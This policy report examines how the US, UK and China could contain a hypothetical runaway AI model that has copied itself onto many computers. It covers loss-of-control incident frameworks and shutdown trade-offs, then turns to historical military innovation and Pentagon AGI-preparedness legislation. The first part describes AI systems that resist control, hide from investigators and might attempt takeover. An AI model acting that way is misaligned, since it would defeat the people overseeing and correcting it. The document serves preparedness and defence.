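The US government has already used an existing power, export control, to stop two AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The letter covered any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to foreign persons anywhere, including its foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

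The government can stop a model within hours if it runs on its developer's computers and the developer obeys. In the hypothetical case, a letter could make the company stop offering the original model, but it would not affect the 256 copies.

If some of these are now on American machines, the FBI could ask a court for permission to remove them. In 2021 it used such a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of private email servers. The president also has broader powers, though they fit awkwardly:

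- Section 706 of the Communications Act lets a president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A company's runaway test is neither, unless lawyers stretch the words a long way.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in response to a threat that comes largely from abroad. That could stop American firms from selling computing power to the copies, but this threat began in an American laboratory.

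British ministers can use the Communications Act 2003 to have a network or communications service suspended for public safety or national security, but a firm that rents out computers may not count as a network or a communications service. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes much further, letting ministers make emergency regulations that can, among other things, requisition or destroy property without compensation. But the event must threaten serious damage, for example to life, supplies of food, water or energy, or communications. Copies of an AI model that have hurt nobody might not meet that test, even if the AI Security Institute thinks they will soon hurt someone.

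Neither government can give orders in the third country. Both belong to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, whose contact points operate around the clock. A member can use them to ask another to preserve data quickly, but that would not stop the computers. The newer US–China incident channel would help only if the computers were in China. Military or intelligence hackers could attack the computers, but they would be intruding on a country that had done nothing wrong.

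Even if officials removed 95 per cent of the 256 copies, the remaining 13 or so, multiplying at the same rate, would number more than 200 again two days later.

### How far a shutdown should go

Researchers disagree most about what a government should do if it can't stop the copies one by one. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, would accept the most drastic measures. He considers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". Response plans are for the extremely costly cases, because governments can only deal with the impossible ones by investing beforehand in preventing them.

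He then separates accidents from adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. In an accident, many AI systems might interact too fast for people to supervise, or a society might have become too dependent on AI to switch it off. He proposes measures at three levels of severity.

| Level | Accident | System that resists control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches and isolation | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI systems as countermeasures |
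| 1 | Emergency limits on computing, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying access to computing, an international response |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries at once | Shutting down power and production, even with catastrophic damage |

The measures for accidents work like circuit breakers. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a reading goes outside its limits. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install equivalents for AI now with fairly little political difficulty. For measures against a system that resists, somebody needs to authorise each escalation, because the system may adapt to the previous one.

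The distinction is sensible, but officials would have to apply it before they understood the system. On the first day of the hypothetical case, they would not know whether the model was resisting anyone. They could begin with isolation, which appears in both columns, and settle that question once they had better evidence.

Other researchers start with institutions. Gruetzemacher summarises two RAND studies from 2025, in which Somani and colleagues proposed an emergency preparedness framework that stresses organisational readiness and coordination among the parties involved, and Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning was urgent and outlined the institutions and rules it would require. A third RAND study, by Vermeer, instead analysed drastic technical options, including shutting down the internet and setting off an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude. None of the ten recommendations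 by Wasil and colleagues is to prepare a shutdown of networks or power. They emphasise detecting the threat and deciding in advance who should respond. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have also examined loss of control mainly as a problem of gaps in government.

These positions are largely compatible. A government needs a named lead to carry out a shutdown competently, and a coordination group can't contain a model unless there are measures it can order. The dispute is over whether a plan should include level 2 at all.

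The cost-loss rule helps here if it includes e, the share of the loss that a shutdown would actually prevent:

p > C / (e × L).

Suppose that closing a country's data centres would cost 20 billion, and that the copies could cause 100 billion of damage. If closure would prevent 60 per cent of that damage, it is worth ordering when the chance of the damage is above 33 per cent. But if nine tenths of the copies are abroad and closure would prevent only 10 per cent, it would save at most 10 billion, so ordering it would be a mistake even if officials were certain of the attack. The value of a national shutdown therefore depends heavily on what other countries do, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that containment might require either coordination or violating another state's sovereignty.

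Gruetzemacher would reply that his level 2 is meant for threats to human survival, for which 100 billion is far too low. That is true, but it also makes a false alarm more dangerous, because a leader who believed such a threat was real could justify almost any damage. He leaves detection and verification out of his framework and writes that the response should still work if both are functioning poorly. Poor detection and verification may be acceptable for a kill switch that resets in an hour, but not for cutting off a country's electricity, which could kill people who depend on medical equipment.

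### Recovery

Gruetzemacher insists on a step between containment and recovery, which he calls threat neutralization. If officials reconnect the networks while working copies of the AI remain, the emergency starts again. After an accident, neutralization may only mean disabling whatever let the systems coordinate. If a system hides from investigators, nobody can be sure they have found every copy.

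Somebody therefore has to declare that it is safe to reconnect, and no American or British law assigns that job. CISA and the NCSC can advise the owners of affected systems, and AISI and the US testing centre could tell them which traces to look for, but each hospital or bank would have to decide for itself when to go back online. Any that reconnected too early would endanger the rest, but if they waited for complete certainty they might never reopen. A plan could name an official to make the declaration and set the number of days that must pass without a copy being detected.

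Planning for recovery also affects decisions earlier in a crisis. A prime minister is more likely to approve a shutdown in time if they know that hospitals have backup power and that shops can get food without the usual networks. Gruetzemacher lists food, medicines and spare electricity supply as priorities for this reason. He also argues that AI systems might be less likely to attempt a takeover if they expected containment to work. This argument is speculative, but backup power would also be useful in many ordinary emergencies.

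### China's emergency system

China handles AI emergencies through its general emergency system. The national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security incidents among the events that officials must prepare for. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The local government where an incident happens normally acts first, and higher levels take over if it can't cope. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area, with approval from the State Council, the country's cabinet.

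In the containment step of the invented case, Chinese leaders would thus have clearer power over networks than American or British leaders. But they would face some of the same difficulties. A restriction inside China would not stop the copies abroad, and if copies were on rented computers in several provinces, it would not be obvious which local government should respond first. Chinese rules grade industrial accidents by deaths, injuries and economic loss, and a model that had copied itself without hurting anyone would hardly register on such a scale. In their 2026 paper on China, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues look to developers' frontier safety policies to support emergency preparedness. Officials could use the thresholds in those policies to grade a model that is dangerous but has not yet done harm.

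### Powers settled before a crisis

A government that can isolate a dangerous AI model can use the same equipment to isolate protesters, as critics of such powers fear. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the Chinese authorities cut the region off from most of the internet and did not restore full access until May 2010. People who are cut off may be unable to tell anyone what is happening or organise a challenge in court.

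Emergency powers also tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and the United States was still renewing it more than 45 years later. Congress can end an emergency against the president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. In an AI emergency, much of the evidence for the emergency may also be secret, and few people outside the companies and agencies involved could check it.

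Officials who lack a suitable power tend to stretch another one. The June order against Anthropic relied on export rules, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting the government's discretion, but a published law would have given the company and its customers a standard to appeal to.

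A legislature that grants emergency powers in advance can also limit them. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Ministers can't use them to change the Human Rights Act or ban strikes. Parliament would probably accept fewer limits if it had to draft the law during an emergency, though critics can fairly say that a frightened parliament will approve whatever ministers ask for under the existing law too. Civil liberties are among the subjects of the Super Intelligence Force's report, and the White House has promised to consult advocates, so the report could propose similar limits even if the Force can't enact them.

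The objection is much stronger against broad powers than narrow ones. An order to stop a named model on a named machine affects one customer. An official could issue it within an hour on the AI institute's evidence, a judge could review it within two days, and the state could pay compensation if the evidence proves wrong. Shutting down a region's networks or electricity could harm millions of people, so a legislature has good reason to demand a vote first or to refuse to grant that power at all.

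Using the narrow power quickly also makes the broad one less tempting. In the invented case, a response after one day takes 16 orders to individual data centres, provided the countries involved cooperate. After three days it takes 256, and a minister with no other plan will start asking about using the broad power on the whole network.

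## How militaries prepared for weapons before they worked

A parliament can pass an emergency law in a day, but an armed force needs years to train people and learn how to fight with a new weapon. A force that waits until the weapon works starts this preparation late. Between the world wars, several forces began to organise around technology that was still crude or did not yet exist. Historians usually count British air defence and American carrier aviation as successes, and the French army's use of tanks as a failure.

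### Radar and the Dowding system

In the early 1930s a bomber crossing the English coast could reach London before fighters waiting on the ground could climb high enough to attack it. Keeping fighters in the air all day would have worn out the aircraft and their pilots, so the Royal Air Force (RAF) needed earlier warning.

Britain already had an organisation that could use early warning of air raids. After German bombers raided London in 1917, Major General Ashmore linked observers, guns and fighters in one network. Jordan recounts in *Invented and Predicted Futures* that the government scrapped almost all of it by early 1920 and then slowly rebuilt it, partly because of a press scare about the French air force that he calls spurious. The RAF also built huge sound mirrors to pick up the noise of approaching engines. In the 1934 exercises the mirrors detected every raid, but the length of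 the warning varied too much.

At the end of 1934 the British Air Ministry formed a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard to look for better air defences. Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, suggested finding aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. Officials proposed a £10,000 grant on condition of a successful demonstration, according to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*. In February 1935 Watson-Watt and his assistant Arnold Wilkins set up a receiver near Daventry, where the BBC had a powerful short-wave transmitter, and watched a screen while a Heyford bomber flew past. They could follow it for about eight miles, according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015). The test showed only that detection was possible, since the equipment could not yet locate the bomber.

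Watson-Watt wanted to build one full-scale radar station first, then a group to cover the Thames Estuary, and a chain along the south and east coasts only if those worked. The government authorised five stations, and the first, at Bawdsey, was operating by August 1936, according to Penley's *Early Radar History*.

#### The Biggin Hill trials

Tizard had meanwhile asked how the RAF would use the information. He wanted to know how soon a fighter could reach a bomber if radar gave the bomber's approximate position ten minutes from the coast. The RAF could test this without a radar station. From August 1936, its bombers acted as raiders over south-east England, while navigators in the operations room at Biggin Hill, in Kent, worked out where fighters should fly to intercept them.

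Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* gives the results of the interception trials, which were flown without radar. At first the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height, and the fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs. The bombers then began changing course, and later height and speed as well, and some interceptions failed because the navigators had to restart their calculations. By April 1937 the navigators were bringing fighters within three miles of the bomber in 85 per cent of twenty trials.

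The trials exposed flaws in the radio equipment that tracked the fighters, and pilots gained confidence that controllers on the ground could bring them home in bad weather. According to an RAF account that Campbell quotes, squadron and station officers were also able to find methods that worked in practice because the trials were free from higher direction. Campbell is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the Air Ministry officer who arranged the trials. She argues that historians have given too much credit to his rival, Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, but that dispute does not affect the trial results.

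In the finished system, radar stations telephoned reports to a filter room at Dowding's headquarters, where staff resolved contradictions between them. The Observer Corps tracked raiders over land. Group commanders chose which squadrons to send, and controllers at stations such as Biggin Hill guided them by radio. The filter room took control in November 1938, about twenty months before the Battle of Britain. Zimmerman's *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) attributes the RAF's success to this ability to turn inaccurate data into useful orders, and traces its origins to the First World War.

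The RAF was much less ready for night raids. Watson-Watt had predicted in February 1936 that good daytime radar would drive an enemy to attack in darkness or cloud. But in April 1937 officers were still reluctant to test night interception because it was harder. Radar small enough to work well inside a fighter did not arrive until 1941, when German bombers had already been raiding British cities at night for months.

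### The Fleet Problems and the American carriers

American naval officers expected a war with Japan to take them across the Pacific, far from their own airfields. Their first aircraft carrier, the *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that entered service in 1922. The navy intended it to be "no more than an experiment", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*.

American naval officers practised using aircraft carriers in war games before they had any. At the Naval War College in Rhode Island, students moved model fleets across a game board, usually with aircraft on both sides. According to MacDonald's *Carrier Evolution V*, Admiral William Sims, the college's president, concluded from the 1921 games that the navy should stop building large battleships and spend the money on new devices. The games also taught officers who were not pilots what aircraft could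 do. The naval staff used the games to test ideas and took the college's advice on the design of carriers and cruisers, according to the Hoover Institution.

The navy then tested its ideas at sea in 21 large exercises called Fleet Problems, from 1923 to 1940. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Albert Nofi's history explains that organisers made up for missing forces with substitutes. One ship could represent several, one aircraft a squadron, and the waters around Hawaii the western Pacific. In the first exercise, off Panama, battleships played the part of carriers, and a single seaplane from one of them counted as a whole air group when it "destroyed" a spillway of the Panama Canal. Mills notes that the Fleet Problems included more mock air attacks on ships than there were real ones in the First World War.

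Historians disagree about how much the war games contributed. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said in 1960 that the Naval War College had played the war with Japan so often that nothing in it came as a surprise. The Hoover Institution calls this claim part of a myth. A USNI Blog post credits the fleet alone with developing carrier tactics, and describes as mystifying how unprepared a navy with this experience was at Pearl Harbor. The games and the fleet's exercises, the Fleet Problems, were closely connected, however. College staff umpired the exercises, and their reports on the games went to the General Board, which advised on what ships to build.

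Naval officers could also specialise in aviation without ruining their careers. A 1926 law reserved command of carriers for officers with aviation training. William Halsey, a destroyer officer who studied at the college, later trained in aviation and became one of the navy's best-known carrier commanders.

Britain had carriers first, so technology does not explain the American lead. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* argues that the American, Japanese and British navies had similar opportunities, and that the Royal Navy fell behind because it did not adapt its command structure and doctrine.

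### French tanks and the methodical battle

France led in tanks and motor vehicles in the 1920s, according to *A Clash of Military Cultures*. Doughty's *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* puts France and Germany at about 2,400 tanks each on the western front in May 1940. Germany massed its tanks in ten armoured divisions. France, which lost the campaign in six weeks, had spread many of its tanks among the infantry and had formed its first heavy armoured divisions only that year.

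French generals had thought hard about the next war. France had lost a large part of a generation between 1914 and 1918, and they expected to fight again with fewer men than Germany. They therefore planned for what they called the methodical battle, in which units advanced from line to line on a strict timetable behind heavy artillery fire. According to Small Wars Journal, the army spent only 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939. Units that follow a timetable need few radios, but they cannot easily respond when the enemy acts unexpectedly.

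Once the army had settled on this doctrine, it judged new equipment by it. Officers criticised some tank designs for being too fast, because a tank only had to keep up with soldiers on foot, according to History of War's *The Seeds of Disaster*, a review of Doughty's later book on French doctrine. A fast tank might otherwise have led the generals to question their plan. From 1935, junior officers needed the high command's approval to publish on doctrine, so they had little chance to object in print. Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, argued for an armoured force, but he wanted professional soldiers to man it, and many politicians distrusted a professional army.

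The History of War reviewer notes that French doctrine resembled the careful, artillery-heavy methods that won battles later in the war. The army might have done better with the same doctrine if it had kept its reserves in the right place. Doctrine therefore explains only part of the defeat, probably including the slow French response after German tanks broke through.

### How the successful forces learned

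The RAF and the US Navy each began with a practical problem, which gave them a way to score their experiments. The RAF, for example, could record whether a fighter reached the bomber. French officers also had a practical problem, but they assumed a slow war and then tested equipment under that assumption. To avoid this mistake, a force has to let someone play an enemy who breaks the plan, as the bomber crews at Biggin Hill did when they began to change course.

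Practising with stand-ins for radar let the RAF train controllers and find faults in its procedures while engineers were still building the stations. This mattered because organisation takes longest to change. In an AI equivalent, human hackers would attack a military network day and night, as a future model might, while the defenders practised with the staff and authority they would have in a real attack.

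Both forces also gave the work to people who could safely report bad results. Biggin Hill's officers were allowed to fail before senior commanders adopted their methods, and American aviators could rise to high command.

Spending on radar rose in steps as the evidence improved. Lynch presents the resulting network as an example of strategy guiding what a force buys. The American carriers fit this pattern less well. The *Langley* was a cheap experiment, but the next two carriers were enormous, and the navy built them on the hulls of battlecruisers that a 1922 naval treaty had forbidden it to finish. The navy learned a great deal from these two ships, although it had not planned to acquire them this way.

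### Which forces adopt a new technology

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz tries to explain why some forces adopt a new way of fighting and others don't. According to Princeton University Press's summary, his adoption-capacity theory is that a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Rich states have the advantage if the technology is expensive. If it requires deep organisational change, even a rich force may fail to adopt it, while a smaller, more flexible one succeeds.

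For AI, the theory gives different predictions for different uses. The examples below are illustrations.

| Money needed | Organisational change needed | Likely adopters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Little | Most armed forces | Translating captured documents |
| Much | Little | Rich forces | Searching all of a country's satellite images every day |
| Little | Much | Flexible forces, including small ones | A cyber unit that lets a downloaded model choose its own next steps |
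| Much | Much | Very few forces | A headquarters that plans whole campaigns with AI agents |

The weak point of Horowitz's theory is that an organisation's ability to change is hard to measure before it has changed. In an exchange published by H-Diplo, critics object that Horowitz judged the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age, and they propose size as a better measure. A defence ministry assessing its own flexibility would get different answers from the two measures.

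General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, keep improving and find uses almost everywhere. In his book on economic power, reviewed by Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Jeffrey Ding argues that nations rise more by spreading such a technology across many sectors than by dominating a few leading industries. Ding and Dafoe (2023) apply this idea to war in *Engines of power*, arguing that these technologies change armed forces broadly and slowly, and mainly benefit forces that can draw on a wide base of civilian skills and industry.

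Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia up to the First World War. The Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and supported domestic firms. It had good electric mines and jammed Japanese radio signals as early as 1904. But Russia had few electricians and no leading electrical companies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans were reading its radio messages. They took about 100,000 Russian prisoners. Russia came far closer to Britain with submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills. This helps rule out poverty or bad organisation as the whole explanation for Russia's trouble with electricity, though it is only one case.

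Militaries also competed with civilian employers for skilled people, as they do now. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

#### Where the two accounts conflict

Horowitz (2018) and Ding and Dafoe both compare AI to electricity and treat buying a technology as only the first step, but they differ on who will gain from AI. Horowitz thinks military AI could spread quickly and narrow the gap between the strongest forces and the rest if it stays close to commercial products, though he allows that the cost of computing could prevent this. Ding and Dafoe expect the gap to persist or widen if the leading militaries also have the strongest civilian AI sectors. They suggest, by analogy with electricity, that the full military effects of AI might not arrive until around the 2050s.

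Suppose a middle-sized country downloads an open-weight model and reorganises one cyber unit around it. Horowitz's account suggests that the unit could soon be dangerous. Ding and Dafoe would compare it to Russia's electric mines, an isolated success in a force that still cannot use AI in its supply, intelligence or repair work. Both could be right. One dangerous unit is enough to threaten another country's waterworks, so defensive planners should prepare for the faster spread that Horowitz describes. A ministry trying to improve its own forces would do better to follow Ding and Dafoe's slower account and train many ordinary engineers before it pays for a few top specialists.

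The 2050s date rests on the assumption that people will have to adapt the technology to each use. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that autonomy sets some AI systems apart from electricity. Since they wrote, models have learned to build their own tools and cross a simulated company network in under a day. If AI agents can also do much of the work of fitting AI into military systems, the delay could be far shorter, although agents cannot persuade senior officers to give up authority. Senior American naval officers who saw radio as a threat to theirs helped delay its full adoption by 15 years.

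### Less time, private builders and hidden rivals

The interwar forces had years to learn. Britain had five years between the Daventry test and the Battle of Britain, and it already had an air defence network dating from 1917. The US Navy had 19 years between the *Langley* and Pearl Harbor. The first phase of the Biggin Hill trials alone took eight months. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, it would more than triple in eight months, and defenders would finish a trial of that length trained against out-of-date attackers. Trials for AI therefore have to be shorter and continual.

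The Air Ministry paid for radar and decided where the stations went. A defence ministry now buys AI from companies that can change, restrict or withdraw a model while officers are still learning to use it. The US Army had a mild version of this problem with electricity. It preferred direct current for its coastal forts while civilian industry was moving to alternating current, and eventually adopted the civilian standard because separate power systems cost too much. Forces can replace a model more easily if they build their procedures around a task rather than one company's product.

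Rivals were also easier to see. British officers could count German bombers, and American officers knew which navy they were likely to fight. The French scare of the 1920s was exaggerated, and it produced useful defences only because early warning and fighters work against any bomber. Preparations aimed at one rival's supposed secret AI model would be worth much less if that model did not exist.

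### The failures that few people study

Lessons drawn from famous successes suffer from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the successes. Suppose armed forces experiment early with 50 immature technologies, and 10 of them work. They ignore another 50, of which 5 later work anyway. A historian who studies the 15 successes will find early experiments in 10 of them, or 67 per cent, and may conclude that experimenting was decisive. But only 20 per cent of the technologies the armed forces experimented with worked, compared with 10 per cent of those they ignored. Experimenting doubles the chance of success in this example, but most experiments still fail.

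In *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, a conference draft, Kuo (2021) finds that nearly all theories of military innovation are based on changes that improved performance. Stephen Rosen, a leading scholar in the field, looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the US military and reported that he found none. *All the Ships that Never Sank* also describes this selection bias toward successful innovations as severe.

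Some preparations failed, including in forces that had succeeded with others. *Buggy Whips and Segways*, in War on the Rocks, describes how the US Navy, which developed carriers, also tried flying aircraft carriers in the 1930s. These combined proven technologies but were still impractical. Kuo's main example of failure is the British army, which experimented with tanks between the wars and drew the wrong conclusion. It built armoured brigades almost entirely out of tanks, expected them to fight with hardly any help from infantry or artillery, and did badly with them in the North African desert in 1941–42. He argues that such mistakes are most likely when a force takes on more commitments with less money, gambles on something new and cuts what already works to pay for it.

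In the late 1950s, the British government decided that guided weapons were about to replace fighter aircraft and planned to cut the fighter force. Jordan writes that within months ministers began to see that it would be many years before the missiles worked as promised. In the 1930s, by contrast, the RAF had kept its fighters and observers while it tested radar. The reporting network it had built around its sound mirrors could also carry radar warnings, so the mirrors were not a complete waste.

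A military that expects AI agents to defend its networks faces a similar choice about its human defenders. If it dismisses them to pay for the agents and the agents perform poorly, it will need years to train replacements. Keeping the human defenders costs money, but they can also test whether the agents can do the job.

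## What defence ministries are doing about more advanced AI

Most military work on AI concerns systems that armed forces can buy now, such as software that picks out targets in surveillance video. The US Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AI that nobody has built. The order is in Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

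Congress told the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its chairs are the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US armed forces. Its other members include the deputy heads of the services and the officials responsible for procurement, research, intelligence and the budget. The text in AGORA lists six duties for the committee.

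| Duty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Make policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists | Systems that approach or reach AGI |
| Forecast the technology over several time horizons | Frontier models, AI agents, new kinds of chip, data centres |
| Assess where adversaries are heading | Their technology, operations and doctrine, and any pursuit of AGI |
| Analyse what advanced AI would do to the Pentagon's own networks | Training, doctrine, resources, effects on future commanders |
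| Write a strategy for adopting it with the risks in view | Human decision-making, ways to override the AI, staff, money, measurable goals |
| Analyse the threat from adversaries who use it | Options for defence and for countering their AI |

The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish all of it except a classified annex. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

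Its main strength is its membership. Unlike a panel of outside experts, the vice chiefs could order changes in training and command like those the RAF and the US Navy made between the wars, and the budget chief could look for the money to fund them.

The committee's members are also very busy. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act for the research group LawAI. They fear that members will hand the work to subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements. The committee may also meet only three or four times before the report is due in January 2027. If it first met in April 2026 and then every three months, its fourth meeting would fall in the month of the deadline.

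By 30 June 2026 no public document showed whether the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so its silence doesn't prove that it missed the April deadline. Basumallik and colleagues also worry about the eleven months after the report, when the committee doesn't have to deliver anything. They want members of Congress to keep asking about it through letters, hearings and briefings.

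In a letter of 3 March, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), US Senator Jim Banks requested a briefing within 60 days and suggested questions for the committee, nearly all about China. They included how well American officials can predict what a Chinese model will do before its release, and which signs, such as electricity use, cooling or chip shipments, would reveal that China had trained a powerful model in a secret data centre. Banks also suggested asking whether AI that does AI research could give one country a lasting lead, and how Washington would find out that China was close to it.

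An analyst could turn several of these questions into indicators, but Banks did not ask how the Pentagon would respond if one of them were met. Congress asked for options only against an adversary's AI, so Section 1535 requires no plan for a crisis that starts inside an American company.

### The proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative

Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, tried to add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the defence act for 2027. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would put the initiative under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The initiative's staff would run wargames and tabletop exercises (discussion-based rehearsals of a crisis) and use them to write response plans. Each plan would explain how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. The staff would also look for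 gaps in the department's legal powers, personnel and contacts.

Harrigan defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields, including weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. He also wanted the Pentagon to divide AGI into tiers according to what a system can do. Officials could then link each tier to a test result.

The amendment would require at least half of the technical staff to have graduate training in AI or equivalent experience, and an exchange programme would send staff to AI companies for at least 90 days at a time. Planners would have a year to work the findings into the Pentagon's contingency plans. The AI office would set measurable goals and explain any missed goals to Congress.

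Harrigan submitted the amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments get a vote. The House passed its defence policy bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The article mentions a new programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon but not Harrigan's initiative, though it is short and could easily have omitted it.

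Congress had not finished the act by mid-November, so the initiative was not law. On 14 July, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the bill, citing its size and the president's military actions involving Iran. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the defence budget at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress passes neither before its term ends in January, both bills lapse and the next Congress has to start again.

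Most of the other AI provisions in the 2027 bills concern systems that already exist. The House committee's version includes a framework for getting new models into use quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee wants a department-wide system for using AI agents and would allow a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The incident-reporting programme could also help with future systems because it would collect reports of failures during development and testing as well as in use.

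Senators have also looked for ways to make the Pentagon meet its deadlines. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet specified objectives. Section 1535 has no comparable penalty if the committee's report is late.

### Buying models before assessing them

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers the models the Pentagon already uses. It requires a team under the chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing them, with rules for performance, testing, security and ethics. The Pentagon must then use the framework to assess every "major" AI system.

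Meanwhile the administration has been speeding up purchases. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and set a target of putting new models into use within 30 days of their public release. On 5 June, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, President Trump gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how that review would fit with the guidelines the Section 1533 team is writing. The deadlines fall in this order:

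| Deadline | What is due | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Futures committee set up | Section 1535 |
| 1 June 2026 | Assessment team set up | Section 1533 |
| 3 October 2026 | Procurement rules updated for faster purchases | Memorandum 11 |
| 31 January 2027 | Futures committee's report | Section 1535 |
| 1 June 2027 | Framework for assessing models | Section 1533 |
| 31 December 2027 | Futures committee ends | Section 1535 |
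| 1 January 2028 | Major AI systems assessed | Section 1533 |

The rules for faster purchasing are due almost eight months before the framework for judging what the Pentagon buys. The futures committee ends the day before the assessments are due, so it may never see the full results.

The assessments are due just over two years after the law was enacted. If the length of hacking task a model can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI gave in February 2026, it would grow about 37-fold in that time. In the first of those years, OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra.

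The comparison is a little unfair to Congress, because a framework is a procedure that officials can apply to models that did not exist when they wrote it. The dates are also deadlines, so the team could finish sooner. The framework has to include a way for the Pentagon to rely on tests by other agencies, which could save months if the government's testing centre has already examined a model.

The definition of a major system leaves a more serious gap, because it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the Pentagon and excludes those used solely for research or testing. Suppose a cyber unit of 40 people gets the strongest hacking model available, while 20,000 clerks use a chatbot to search personnel files in a sensitive database. The Pentagon would have to assess the chatbot but not the hacking model. Basumallik and colleagues suspect that some of the most powerful systems will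 have only a few users.

Senior Pentagon officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to give Congress its reasons within 30 days of a waiver, though the weapon may already be in the field by then.

### Asking AI companies for forecasts

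In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic said its work would include helping defence officials anticipate how adversaries might use AI, drawing on its experience of forecasting risk.

Buying forecasts from a developer makes sense, since its staff see new AI capabilities first. But the company also sells models to the customer it is advising. It could sell more by exaggerating what rivals will soon be able to do, and avoid restrictions by playing down the faults of its own models. The Pentagon could limit this by asking several companies for dated predictions about the same AI capabilities and checking later who was right.

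Such an arrangement also depends on good relations between the ministry and the company. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February 2026, seven months after the announcement. A defence ministry that relied on one company for its forecasts could lose them in a similar dispute.

### The office with three of its ten staff

On 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a report on how the Pentagon oversees its AI projects. The Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the department follow its guidelines, was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. Of 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant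 to share advice across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department described problems from that period that more collaboration could have eased.

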